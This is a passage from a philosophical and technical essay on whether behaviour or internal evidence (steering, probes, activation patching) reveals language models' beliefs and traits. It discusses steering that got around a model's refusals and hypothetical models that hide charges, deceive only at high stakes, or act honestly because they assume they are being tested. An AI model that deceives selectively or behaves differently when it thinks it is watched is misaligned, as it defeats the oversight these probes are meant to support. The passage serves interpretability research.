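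Methods that search for an effective direction were especially likely to find the planted pathways. The problem seems rarer without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their usual range, but the figure was about 30% in one test on a Qwen model, where Liu and Chen had barred the search from using the genuine direction.

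So if researchers also check the later layers, they can use artificial states to show that a direction probably causes flattery through the model's usual processing. They can study what causes the state separately, using ordinary prompts without steering. They can also replace a state instead of adding to it, by copying the activations from a conversation with a proud user into one with a neutral user. The copied state is one the model has actually entered, although its combination with the rest of the new conversation may still be unusual.

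### Belief, acceptance and context

Researchers might misidentify a state even if it has the right causes and effects in one setting. Friedman and Duede argue this using the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. An engineer may plan as though the lowest estimate of a cable's strength were correct, without believing that it is. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts varies with what is at stake. Both guide action and are fairly coherent, so a probe could largely satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief and still be detecting acceptance.

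Similarly, a model might be honest because it has a lasting concern for the truth, or because it treats truthfulness as a working policy for certain kinds of conversation. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by observing behaviour in varied settings. They propose varying the model's training, instructions, prompts and tools, as well as the material that has built up in a conversation.

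They cite a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about such issues, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. The researchers could discover this without looking inside the models or deciding whether the models really had beliefs.

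*Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a 2017 paper by Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, makes a parallel argument about brains. It quotes the neuroscientist David Marr, who compared trying to explain perception by studying only neurons to trying to explain flight by studying only feathers. One of the paper's own examples is weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark through distortions in an electric field they generate. Researchers had long studied these fish by distorting the field over the whole body. They then tracked how the fish hunt and found that prey causes small, local distortions, and that the fish treat the wide ones as signals from other fish. When researchers applied local distortions, they discovered a filtering system in the brain that the earlier experiments had missed.

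Another of their examples shows what behaviour leaves out. Barn owls and gerbils can both locate a sound in the dark. Researchers learned what to look for by analysing the task, but they had to study the circuits to find that the two animals use different methods. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that "behavioral work provides understanding, whereas neural interventions test causality". This gives behaviour priority without making internal evidence redundant.

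Two other neuroscientists question how far behaviour can guide the search. *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (Buzsáki, 2020) criticises the use of terms such as "memory" for both the thing to be explained and its explanation, as in "we have memory because we remember". The brain may have no part that corresponds exactly to "memory", and a model may have none that corresponds to "sycophancy". *But What Behavior?* (Froemke, 2026) argues that adaptable species such as rodents and humans may have no native habitat, and so no natural behaviour for researchers to start from. A language model that writes code, comforts people and plays villains is at least as adaptable. Friedman and Duede's advice to vary the setting leaves open which settings matter most.

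In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) favour behaviour more strongly. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever hold that findings about a model's mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. They imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains what the brain does but is not directly part of its neural circuits. Someone who recorded only neurons would never find the module, but nobody could explain how the brain works without referring to it.

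They are probably right that internal findings are not necessary, since people recognised one another's beliefs long before anyone studied the brain. But the module shows only that researchers can look in the wrong place. If it constrains what the brain does, it must affect some neurons, and experiments on those neurons could reveal an influence that the known circuits do not explain. Internal findings can also be good evidence without being necessary or sufficient, just as fingerprints can be good evidence of guilt.

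Friedman and Duede accept that interpretability is worth pursuing, and one way to combine it with varied settings is to adapt their own example. Researchers could tell a model that a cable will hold up either a bookshelf or a footbridge, give it the same evidence about the cable's strength, and record a probe's reading for "the cable is strong enough". The required strength would have to be the same in both cases, so that only the harm from a mistake differed. The reading should then stay the same if it tracks belief, but be lower for the footbridge if it tracks acceptance.

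Internal evidence can also improve behavioural tests. Friedman and Duede want tests to be severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. Whether 500 honesty tests are severe depends on how often a dishonest model recognises that it is being tested. Its answers would not show how often this happens, but a probe for evaluation awareness might, if it were reliable.

### When behaviour and internal evidence conflict

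These replies suggest a middle position, in which researchers form hypotheses from behaviour and intervene on internal states to decide between some of them. This works well for owls and gerbils, where the behavioural and internal evidence are consistent, but it is harder to apply when the two seem to conflict.

Mishra and colleagues tested a Llama model whose developers had used a special form of safety training. It refused every harmful request, even with a prompt that overcame most refusals in the other models tested, but when they steered it, it complied about nine times in ten. These results appear to conflict, since the model's behaviour suggests a firm disposition to refuse and the steering suggests a fragile one.

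But the first result is about what users could get the model to do with the prompts tried, while the second is about what someone with access to its activations could do. Steering shows that the refusals depend on an internal state, as a realizer functionalist would expect of a genuine trait. Neither result shows whether the trait is internalized, because neither shows whether the state would still operate if the model thought nobody was watching.

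Behavioural and internal evidence conflicted in the tests with planted pathways. After a misleading intervention, a model gave the expected answer, which seemed to confirm that researchers had found its normal mechanism, but the check on later layers indicated that they had not. When the planted pathway drove units outside their usual range, switching it off generally showed that the check was right. Observing more of the same answers could not have resolved the conflict, because an intervention that used the normal mechanism would have produced them too.

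Even here the internal check relied on behaviour, because it defined "normal" by what happened inside the model as it answered a chosen set of prompts. If that set is too narrow, the check will misclassify a rare but natural pathway as foreign. Suppose a model deceives people only when large sums of money are at stake, and the set includes no such conversation. An intervention that activated the pathway behind this deception would look like an artefact, even though it had revealed something true about the model.

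The middle position also needs amending, because internal findings can supply hypotheses too. Suppose a model seems honest in every setting, but a deception probe gives high readings whenever it discusses fees. Researchers should first suspect the probe's labels. If subtracting the probe's direction from the model's activations changes nothing, the model may only be representing the idea of deceit. But if the model then mentions charges it had been leaving out, researchers have found a kind of dishonesty that nobody had thought to test for, and the old transcripts will confirm it.

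In that case the conflict disappears once researchers know which behaviour to examine. It might never disappear with model C, which takes every conversation for a test and so would always answer honestly. If researchers found in C what looked like a plan to deceive, they might have to interpret it by comparing it with similar states that had led other models to deceive.
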